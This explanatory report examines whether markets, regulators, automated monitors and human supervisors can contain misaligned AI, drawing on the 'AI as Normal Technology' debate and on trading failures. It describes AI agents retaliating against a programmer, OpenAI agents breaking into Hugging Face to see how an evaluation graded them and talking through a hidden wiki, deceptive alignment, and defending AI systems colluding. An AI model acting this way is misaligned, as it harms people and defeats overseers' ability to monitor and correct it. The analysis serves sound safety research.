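# Containing misaligned AI through markets, governments, monitoring and human supervision

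## The question and what an effective check needs

A misaligned AI is one that pursues something its developers or users did not intend. The term covers small failures, such as a customer-service bot that closes complaints without solving them because its developers rewarded it for closing them. It also covers the case that worries safety researchers most, in which a very capable system works against the people in charge of it.

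Misuse is a different problem, in which the system does what a person tells it to do and the person means harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts the dangers by where the bad intent lies. If a hacker gets a model's help in attacking critical infrastructure, the user is the adversary. If a model gives its overseers wrong answers that survive their scrutiny, although it knows enough to tell they are wrong, the AI system is the adversary. If an agent (an AI model that takes actions with tools over many steps) runs a power grid and burns out a line because it had no information about overdue maintenance, the harm is a mistake and there is no adversary. The border between misalignment and mistake is blurry, because the test is whether the system caused the harm "knowingly", and Shah and colleagues count even a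 bias learned in training as a kind of knowledge.

Misalignment already happens outside the laboratory. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal analysis of crimes by AI agents, describes an agent that wrote and published an attack on a programmer's reputation, on its own initiative, after the programmer rejected its code.

Alignment also depends on whose intentions count. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, where a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it also respects the interests of everyone it affects. Their example is a recommendation system that maximises engagement on a social network and polarises its users. If the operator learns of this and carries on, the system is doing what its operator wants, so pressure to change it has to come from outside.

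Technical alignment is work on a model itself, mainly through training, to make it pursue what people intend. Shah and colleagues treat it as one of two lines of defence. The second is to assume that training has failed, treat the AI system as an untrusted insider, and limit the damage through monitoring and restricted access. In this report, "without technical alignment" means that nobody can trust the model's goals, and the question is how much everything around the model can do in that case. An outside check is anything other than the model's own dispositions that detects, deters or stops its harmful acts.

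The idea has a precedent, because societies already rely on people whose motives they cannot inspect. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. An employer, for example, delegates work to an employee who may have different goals, and cannot watch the employee all day. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, applies the same analysis to AI and concludes that institutions will have to manage misalignment continuously, because engineering alone cannot remove it.

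### Four kinds of check

A restaurant is subject to all four kinds of check this report covers. Diners who fall ill stop coming, which is a market check. A health inspector can close the kitchen, which is a government check. An alarm that sounds when the refrigerator gets too warm is automated monitoring, and a head chef who tastes a dish before it leaves the kitchen is human supervision.

Markets check AI mostly through customers who cancel and investors who sell. Governments can ban a use, tax it, fine a company or revoke a licence. An automated monitor is software, often another AI model, that watches an AI system's actions or its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes while working through a task) and raises alerts. Human supervision extends from the employee who reads an agent's output to the organisation's board. In its strictest form, called a human in the loop, a person must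 approve each action before the system takes it. Some arrangements don't fit neatly into any of these four categories, such as an embedded evaluator, who is an outside assessor working inside an AI company with access close to an employee's.

### Five steps

For any of these checks to work, someone or something must complete five steps: notice the harm, attribute it to a particular system and the people behind it, decide what to do, stop the activity, and repair the damage. For example, a diner who gets sick from dinner but blames lunch has noticed the harm but misattributed it, so the kitchen responsible stays open.

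Attribution may be the step where AI differs most from older technologies. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) imagines a householder who lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out many cheap agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection. Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identification to mean tying an act to a responsible human. "Thick" identification, which is harder, means telling one AI agent from another as a lasting entity with coherent goals.

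Harm is also easier to trace to its cause in some industries than in others. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that a crash is fairly easy to trace to a faulty vehicle, while researchers still disagree about which social problems are caused by social media feeds.

Completing only some of the steps may achieve nothing. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town of AI agents that could steal, punch and set fire to buildings. In one condition, the researchers had every action digitally signed, so each crime left proof of who did it, but they attached no rule or penalty to the record. Crime stayed at the same level as without signatures. But when victims could file reports from anywhere and the town acted on them, the record proved 92% of reports, compared with 42%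 when only witnesses could confirm them. All the agents ran on one model, Grok, and the researchers helped design the record-keeping system they were testing, so these figures are at best a first indication.

### Time

Response time is the time from the first harmful act until someone or something effectively stops it. It includes the time needed to notice the harm, attribute it, decide what to do and stop it. For a check to work, these steps together must take less time than the harm takes to become irreversible.

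Suppose an agent that manages a company's files starts deleting customer records at midnight. Staff notice at eight in the morning, then take three hours to trace the deletions to the agent, two to get a manager's decision and one to cut off its access, for a total response time of 14 hours. The company can restore everything if it keeps each backup for 24 hours, but not if it overwrites the backup every 12 hours, even though its staff respond just as quickly. If the agent had been emailing the records to strangers, the harm would have been irreversible within seconds.

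So no single speed makes a check fast enough, and slow institutions can work well against harms that build slowly or that money can compensate for. But AI tends to leave checks less time to work. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) stresses that an agent acts at machine speed across many copies, while the person responsible for it cannot supervise each act. Shah and colleagues add that supervision becomes harder as a system's abilities surpass the overseer's, especially at machine speed, so their plan uses AI to help with oversight.

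Automation can shorten the response. A circuit breaker, a rule that halts activity automatically when a set limit is crossed, removes the wait for a human decision. Hyland-Wood and colleagues used a rule that blocked harmful actions before they took effect, which brings the response time to zero. Across 18 runs, the rule blocked 341 attempted crimes and no crime succeeded. But someone must first define the harm in terms a machine can check. A rule can block a command to burn down a building, but the rules in this study could not determine whether a message misleads its reader.

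### Independence

Several imperfect checks can add up to a very good one, provided that they fail on different occasions. Take three checks that each miss 10% of harmful acts. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that half of each check's misses come from one shared blind spot, a kind of failure that all three miss for the same reason. That blind spot alone lets through 5% of harmful acts. The other half of the misses remain independent and add almost nothing:

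0.05 + (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%.

About 500 of every 10,000 harmful acts (5%) now get through, compared with 10 if the checks were independent. Adding seven more checks with the same blind spot would leave the rate at 5%.

The formula comes from reliability engineering. A handbook of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes it as the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each component's failures (here one half) affects every component in the group at once. Plant operators mostly use finer models that also allow for two components out of three failing together, but the simple model is still useful when data are scarce, as they are for AI oversight. The handbook also reports that in 1998, at the Sequoyah nuclear plant, the packing failed in both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven pumps, which contained a similar part despite their different drives.

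*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the two extreme cases for combining safeguards. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures coincide perfectly, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection. The paper compares seven techniques for aligning models and tentatively finds that many share the same weaknesses. It covers training methods, but the same arithmetic applies to outside checks.

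The evidence suggests that AI checkers are not very independent of one another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

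The obvious remedy is to take the checker from a different company than the model it checks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested something close to this with 15 openly available models. For two checkers with error rates p₁ and p₂, and a correlation ρ between their errors, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

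Two checkers with error rates of 10% and 5% will both be wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and 5% of the time if the better checker's errors all coincide with the other's. Gorbett and colleagues read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the verdicts. Correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors and the checkers' individual error rates account for the rest, so a more accurate checker can help more than a less similar one. The models here judged fixed statements, and the overlap may be larger when one model judges another's output.

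Adding a human supervisor does not automatically restore independence either. People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, and a supervisor who approves whatever the monitor approves will miss the same problems.

### Deterrence

A check can also work before anything happens, by making harmful acts a bad bargain. Breaking a rule does not pay if

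gain < chance of getting caught × penalty.

Say a company can save $2 million by skipping a safety test. The regulator notices half of all skipped tests, traces half of those to the responsible firm, and penalises 40% of the firms it traces. The chance of a penalty is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10%. If the fine is $10 million, the expected penalty is $1 million, which is less than the company saves by skipping the test. Tripling either the fine or the chance of a penalty would raise the expected penalty to $3 million, which is more than the company saves.

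Research summarised by Hyland-Wood and colleagues finds that, in human societies, the certainty of detection deters people more than the severity of punishment, although the two remedies are equal in theory. But certainty is hard to achieve. In New South Wales, legal action begins within 90 days for about 30% of non-domestic assaults and 21% of thefts from a person.

All of this assumes an actor who loses something when penalised. When the actor is an AI system, the obvious people to penalise are its developer and its user. An article in Lawfare lists several ways to hold them liable, including negligence, product liability and strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, but argues that penalties after the fact will not be enough. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a gap in which nobody is responsible, because the developer did not foresee the crime and the user did not intend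 it. That gap seems widest in criminal law, where intent matters most, whereas strict liability does not require intent. Even so, Arbel and colleagues argue that penalising only the humans is like penalising only the employer when an employee commits murder. Even a careful employer may have been unable to prevent the crime.

Could the penalty fall on the AI system itself? *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe 2025) notes that the law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2025) raises the more practical doubt that agents do not by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear what a fine or a prison term would do. Arbel and colleagues answer that a penalty can work on an agent without feelings, as long as it sets back whatever goal the agent is pursuing and the agent is competent enough to take this into account. They propose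 companies that humans own and AI systems run, which would hold money and computing power that a penalty could take away.

The proposal depends on penalizing the right agent, and *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that a sanctioned agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as a dishonest trader closes one firm and opens another. It suggests requiring agents to have registered capital or insurance, and cites maritime law, which treats a ship as a legal person because its owners are often out of reach. A deeper difficulty is that an agent able to weigh a penalty can also estimate when it is unlikely to be caught.

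Early evidence from the simulated town does not favour deterrence. In the study where agents could report crimes from anywhere, one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of simulated time. Other agents committed somewhat fewer crimes when proof was more certain. But the researchers' instructions had prompted the main offender to behave as it did, so agents with other instructions may not be as indifferent to sanctions.

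### Two positions

Some writers think outside checks can be the main way to contain misaligned AI. They argue that companies that deploy poorly controlled systems will lose customers and licences, and that the main defences belong outside the model, where they work whatever its goals are. Narayanan and Kapoor take this view in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Robin Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* makes the related argument that, with capable robots, a shared law that keeps the peace matters more than agreement on values. Others think such checks are too slow, give way under commercial or political pressure, or fail once the systems are more capable than whoever is checking them. Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* imagines such a failure in a society that handles AI more competently than he expects the real one to.

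## The argument that ordinary institutions are enough

The fullest case for relying on outside checks is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They mean that AI will change society over decades, only as fast as people and organisations can adopt it, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or a technical breakthrough. This doesn't require anyone to solve alignment, but companies must have good reasons to keep their AI under control, and regulators must step in where those reasons are too weak.

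### Capability and power

Many arguments that AI could escape human control start from the idea that AI systems will become far more intelligent than people and that the more intelligent side wins. Narayanan and Kapoor think these arguments leave out the important step from capability, or what a system can do, to power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power because of their knowledge and tools.

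On this view, people lose control of AI in two stages. Growing capability gives AI systems more power, and then the powerful systems act against people's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, so the choice is which stage to prevent. Those who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, mostly doubt that anyone can keep power from a sufficiently capable system, so they rely on alignment to keep it from misusing that power. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from getting the power. For example, a model that is excellent at planning bank transfers can't steal money if it has no access to a bank account.

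An obvious objection is that a capable enough system could use its abilities to gain power, for example by breaking into a bank or talking an employee into helping. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people working with AI tools will roughly keep up with AI working alone. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. When a task needs superhuman speed, as in running a nuclear reactor, people automate the fast parts with narrow tools and keep control of the whole.

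The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It agrees that forecasting and persuasion have limits, but sees no reason why those limits should lie at the level of today's best humans. An observer in 1980 would have taken professional pundits for the best possible forecasters. Researchers later found individual "superforecasters" who beat them, and then teams with software that did better still. The disagreement matters because controls that keep power away from an AI system only work while the system can't get around them.

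### Controls outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust alignment largely because, they argue, a model lacks the context to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. When someone requests a persuasive email, the model has no way to determine whether it is for marketing or fraud, because the rest of an attacker's plan exists only in the attacker's software. Giving the model enough personal data to judge the user's intentions would create a new security risk.

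This is a good argument about misuse, but it doesn't carry over well to misalignment. Training might remove a model's own bad goal without giving it more context about the user, even if training can never teach it to recognise every fraudster. For misalignment, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defences such as secure infrastructure work against a misaligned system as well as against a human attacker, and that organisations try out technology in minor jobs before trusting it with major ones. If a robot that has to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them or ignores traffic laws, its owner will shut it down long before anyone lets it run a factory.

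That filter catches clumsy systems but is much weaker against deceptive alignment, where a system behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending, and so would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception only an engineering problem, though an important one. They point out that developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and put several layers of defence around the model.

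They are just as sceptical of the opposite extreme, in which a person approves every action. This gives up most of the benefit of automation, so they expect either that the reviewer will become a rubber stamp or that the company will lose out to a less careful competitor. The controls they prefer lie in between, and most come from older branches of engineering. Take an AI agent that pays a company's invoices:

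- An audit tests the agent on last year's invoices before it handles real money, and repeats the test from time to time.
- A monitor alerts an employee when the agent pays a supplier that the company has never used.
- A fail-safe makes the agent hold all payments if it loses its connection to the supplier database.
- A circuit breaker stops all payments once the day's total passes $50,000, much as stock exchanges halt trading after a steep fall.
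- Under the principle of least privilege, the agent can make payments but can't change suppliers' bank details.
- A 24-hour delay before the money leaves makes each payment reversible.

None of these controls depends on the agent's goals, and they need little human attention, since the employee only looks at unusual payments. But someone has to foresee what could go wrong to set the limits, and every limit makes the agent a little less useful. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that companies will always be tempted to let AI complete larger tasks from start to finish. They expect the resulting risks to hold companies back, so their argument depends mainly on companies' incentives.

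### Does unsafe AI lose money?

Narayanan and Kapoor write that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They predict that people will stay in control mainly because of market forces, with regulation in support.

Whether this is true depends on who pays for the errors. Suppose a company's AI system has a 10% chance each year of causing $50 million of damage, and better controls would reduce the chance to 1% at a cost of $1 million a year. The controls prevent an average of

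(0.10 − 0.01) × $50 million = $4.5 million

of damage a year, so society should want them. If the company pays for all the damage, it will want them too. But if nine tenths of the damage falls on other people, the controls save the company only $450,000 a year, less than half of what they cost. Poorly controlled AI then makes perfectly good business sense.

Narayanan and Kapoor know this problem well. They list industries that competed by cutting corners on safety, including American steamboats, mines, meatpacking and early aviation, and explain that companies could do this because others bore the costs. Inspections, liability and certification stopped it by making unsafe firms pay. So they are claiming that markets will work if regulators correct them. They also name cases where even regulated markets might fail, such as a company so large that its collapse would come too late to help anyone,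 or an obscure user whose agent escapes and copies itself. They leave military AI out of their analysis, which the AI Futures Project considers a serious omission because armed forces buy their AI from the same companies that governments would have to restrain.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, expanded cautiously and has the best safety record. General Motors' Cruise was more aggressive and had worse results. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and critics often accused Tesla of using its customers as test subjects. By April 2025, Waymo was ahead, Cruise was about to close, Uber had sold its unit, and Tesla faced lawsuits and investigations. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these outcomes.

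The details of Cruise's failure support them, but also show how much the market depended on a regulator. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later admitted that it had filed a false report about the accident with federal regulators, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. The decisive action came from a state agency that could take away Cruise's permits, and most AI products don't need permits.

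Uber's exit took longer. One of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and the company sold its self-driving unit in December 2020. In 2025 it began offering rides in Waymo's cars in Austin. Tesla fits the theory least well. It started its own robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, and two months later a Florida jury ordered it to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance software. An aggressive company can evidently be ordered to pay large damages and still expand. Four companies are also a small sample, and Waymo had other advantages, including an early start and a very rich parent company. Still, the technology itself seems to have turned out well. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe self-driving cars as safer than human drivers and complain that people resist them anyway.

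Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media went differently. Algorithmic feeds are a kind of AI, and market pressure arguably made them worse, as TikTok's success pushed competitors to rely more heavily on recommendations. Regulators were slow to act, and Narayanan and Kapoor point to the difficulty of tracing social harms to a feed and the lack of established standards. Societies have had more than a century to decide what they expect of cars, and in the early decades they did not hold manufacturers responsible for safety.

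They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Misaligned AI could resemble either, but a system that hides its mistakes would be even harder to hold to account than a social media feed.

The way people use chatbots also casts doubt on the idea that AI has to prove itself in minor roles first. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours after an update. Its owners took it down briefly, and after it returned millions of people went on asking it factual questions, as the AI Futures Project notes. The group also cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor based their case for slow adoption partly on hospital software that an institution has to test, buy and install, but a doctor can use a chatbot on a phone without any of those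 steps. The speed of adoption may therefore depend on the most aggressive users, however careful the average hospital is.

### Law in place of shared values

An older argument also puts the defence outside the AI system, but relies more on law than on customers. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares choosing future robots to choosing a country to retire to. People would look for low prices, neighbours they like, and protection from theft and violence, and few would study surveys of the inhabitants' values. Hanson argues that while robots are about as capable as humans, people should want them to be productive and law-abiding. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans will have little work to offer and will live off their property, as retirees do. In his view, what the robots want hardly matters at either stage, as long as they get it by trade.

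Laws have a practical advantage over values because outsiders can check whether someone obeys them. An inspector can find out whether a factory dumps waste in a river much more easily than whether its managers care about the river. The same is true of an AI system, whose values are hard for even its developer to determine and harder for everyone else.

But Hanson's scenario, in which humans retire comfortably, depends on robots using the same law among themselves as they use with humans. AI systems could respect each other's property but not ours. Colonial societies often did something similar, enforcing contracts between settlers while taking land from the people who already lived there.

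Hanson's later answer, in Overcoming Bias' *Chalmers Reply #2*, is to make the two kinds of promise hard to separate. Older generations would pay younger ones to keep certain loyalties, through retirement and bequest contracts that courts enforce the same way for everyone. The younger generations would hesitate to break these contracts for fear that contract law as a whole would start to fail. This works if an AI system that sees another one cheat a human starts to worry that it could be cheated next. It may not worry if there is a clear line between humans and AI systems, and the colonial example suggests that such lines can last a long time. Hanson admits that his approach would not work in every scenario, but he thinks it is far easier than proving that an AI system has good values and that every system it builds will have them too.

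AI systems might not need to break the law if they could change it. One reader of Overcoming Bias imagined them outnumbering humans and voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes machines. The same reader noted that hyperinflation would wipe out the savings humans were living on.

Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving AI systems a stake in the law by letting them make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Their reasoning starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two parties does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off with peace. In an illustration with made-up numbers, peace is worth 3 to each side, attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 4, being the victim is worth 0, and mutual attack is worth 1 to each. Each side does better by attacking whether its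 opponent is peaceful (4 instead of 3) or hostile (1 instead of 0).

If legal rights let the two sides trade, peace becomes more valuable. If trade adds 2 to each side's payoff from peace, peace is worth 5 to each, while attacking a peaceful partner is still worth only 4. Attacking remains the best response to an attacker, so the rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it. If AI systems eventually need nothing that humans can sell, the gains from trade shrink towards zero and the original dilemma returns. As with Hanson's proposal, the protection may be strongest while AI systems are still close to human ability.

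### The far more capable adversary

This limit is the AI Futures Project's main objection to Narayanan and Kapoor. The group considers outside controls an important part of any safety plan while AI is near human level, and in its own scenario a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. It thinks controls might work indefinitely if AI never went far beyond human level in capability or independence, but it doesn't expect AI to stay there.

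The AI Futures Project explains why controls would then fail with a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password is enough against everyone else, but nothing helps against Mossad. Intelligence agencies that face such opponents have excellent computer security, but they still check whether their own employees are secretly working for the other side. The project sees alignment as the equivalent of that check, and would rather avoid having a superintelligence as an enemy than rely on computer security to stop it.

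Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that Mossad is dangerous because it has money, staff and the backing of a state. An AI system without any of these may be very capable and still not be much of a threat. This is the distinction they draw between capability and power. But AI companies have strong reasons to give their most capable systems a great deal of access. The AI Futures Project expects those systems to do much of the research that produces their successors, inside companies that face little regulation and are quick to use their own latest models. The strongest systems might then operate under looser controls than the weaker ones that hospitals and banks use.

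Using AI to defend against AI only helps if the defending systems are aligned. Narayanan and Kapoor note that advances that help attackers help defenders too. The AI Futures Project objects that this defense fails if both the attacking and defending systems are misaligned. In the worst branch of its scenario, the United States and China each rely on AI systems to defend against the other's, and the two countries' systems make a deal with each other.

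Despite these differences, both camps want transparency requirements, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and the AI Futures Project calls its opponents "75% allies". They mostly disagree about how long ordinary controls will be able to handle AI. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the normal-technology framework as correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. The AI Futures Project expects such a discontinuity soon. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 reports that all its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

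The evidence so far is mixed. Kapoor and colleagues had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. But METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. AI can evidently speed up research well before it can do all of it, which leaves institutions less time to adapt even if progress never jumps suddenly.

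### What changed in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor revised parts of their argument during 2026. In May they published another essay with the Knight First Amendment Institute in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the economy but not of the dangers. They stressed that slow adoption offers no protection against attackers, who don't have to reorganise a company before using a new tool. Their answer is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm from any source. For example, hospitals, schools and power grids would get help finding security flaws, and suppliers of synthetic DNA would screen orders better.

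They prefer resilience to restricting what AI companies can release, because openly available models are at most months behind the best ones, so restrictions would gain little time. But they also describe the US government's record on resilience as underwhelming, and blame decades of accumulating procedures and veto points. Even if resilience needs only normal policymaking, the United States is not good at that by their own account, which is awkward for an argument based on existing institutions.

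Loss-of-control incidents followed in 2026, including one in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) reviewed the incidents that September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They argue that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in, and that OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions. They see this as a reason to invest in control before investing more in alignment.

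They also acknowledge several mistakes. They paid too little attention to what can go wrong while a company is still developing and testing a model, because their framework focused on what happens after release. They underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. They were also too confident that companies would take basic precautions. This last mistake weakens the original argument most. OpenAI had the money and expertise to control its agents, and a valuable reputation to protect. If business sense did not lead such a company to use existing methods, it is hard to see why it would work reliably elsewhere.

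Their record on predictions is mixed. Their prediction of slow economic impact has held up best. In May they could point to average economic growth, US unemployment below 5%, and rising employment even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. Their view of cybersecurity has held up less well. In 2025 they expected better tools for finding software flaws to favour defenders. By September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan found it plausible that AI would shift the advantage to attackers, and called for urgent action.

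They also count the incidents as support for what they call the continuity hypothesis, that dangerous behaviour will appear early, while it is still fairly harmless. The agents were bad at hiding their traces, the harm was small and the public reaction was fierce. This is evidence that a warning can come in time, but it comes only from the cases that people discovered, which are bound to include the clumsy ones, and we can't tell from those how many others went unnoticed. Some of the OpenAI agents' other activity, including their use of an old wiki to communicate, did not become public until weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

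Kapoor et al. (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, expected scores on existing benchmarks to be close to the maximum by 2028, which already looks likely for many of them. They also expected AI to remain unsuitable until at least 2029 for settings that demand very high reliability. If that is right, institutions have some time, provided organisations wait for reliable systems before using AI in such settings.

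By late 2026 the position was less confident and more demanding than it had been in 2025. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and propose standards for how those companies govern themselves. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with capability, given the right investments and policies. In November, Kapoor and colleagues called alignment only one part of a broad set of defences, and wrote that institutions need serious reforms to keep serving their purpose. Their view is close to that of the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper, who argues that safety is a never-ending task for institutions, not a technical problem that can be solved once. A company that controls its current agents well has to do so again for the next model, and its staff and rules have to keep up.

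## Automated trading and its emergency stops

On American exchanges, software decides within thousandths of a second what to buy and sell. When it goes wrong, someone has to stop it before anyone understands what is happening, so finance has decades of experience with the kind of circuit breakers that Narayanan and Kapoor want for AI. The programs in the two best-documented failures were simple and not misaligned in any meaningful sense, so they should have been easy for outside checks to handle.

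### The flash crash

The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* is the official account of that day's crash. It was written by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies.

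The fund used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell about 900 in the next. If panic then doubled the volume, it would sell twice as fast, however far the price had fallen. High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume without bringing in new buyers. The program finished selling in 20 minutes, whereas the fund had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, partly by hand.

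By about 2:45 the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down about 9%. CME Group's futures exchange then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. CME's chairman told the Senate that the price had dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, automatically triggering the pause (Duffy, 2010). Five seconds gives a person hardly any time to think, but it was enough for some of the selling pressure to ease and for new buy orders to arrive. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

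Trading in shares was still disrupted, because shares traded on many exchanges that had no common pause. Many trading firms had switched off their own programs when prices stopped making sense, which left few serious buyers. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Most shares were back near their earlier prices by 3 p.m. That evening the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from those just before the collapse. Someone who had sold a $40 share for $17 did not get it back, because that price was less than 60% below the earlier one.

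A market-wide circuit breaker already existed, but the Dow did not fall the 10% needed to reach its first trigger, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by the exchanges. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the first-level halt did not apply after 2:30 p.m. and the fund started selling at 2:32.

People still disagreed about the cause long after prices had recovered. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, thought there was "no one culprit" (Chilton 2010, *Crash Cart*). CME Group (2010) objected that the fund's order was a legitimate hedge and made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. In April 2015 the US Justice Department announced charges against Navinder Sarao, a London trader, for placing large orders he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. The exchange's pause had worked in five seconds,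 although almost five years later it still wasn't fully established who was responsible. An automatic halt doesn't depend on knowing that, because it stops everyone.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm failed. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

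In late July 2012 Knight installed new software on the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old program originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting function without retesting the program. The new software also reused the signal that once started the old program.

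When the market opened on 1 August, some orders reached the eighth server and started the old program, which kept sending orders after the customers' orders were filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 small orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

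Knight had an early warning. From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with an error message that named the old program. Nobody had designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior employees noticed a huge position building up in one of the firm's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy and didn't show the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them.

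The figures in the SEC's order give an idea of what an automatic limit could have done. Knight built up $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in about 2,700 seconds, which is an average of

$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 ≈ $2.5 million per second.

At that pace the account would have reached its $2 million limit in less than a second. Knight took 45 minutes to respond because its engineers tried to find the fault while the system stayed connected to the market, and they had no instructions on when to disconnect it. One of their attempts made things worse, because they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and orders then started the old program on those servers too.

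The SEC already had a rule against this kind of failure. Its market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers' systems to check every order before it goes to an exchange. The systems must apply pre-set limits on how much each customer and the whole firm can have at risk, and must block orders that look like errors or duplicates. The broker must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. EU rules in force since 2018 also require trading firms to have a "kill functionality" that can cancel all their open orders at once.

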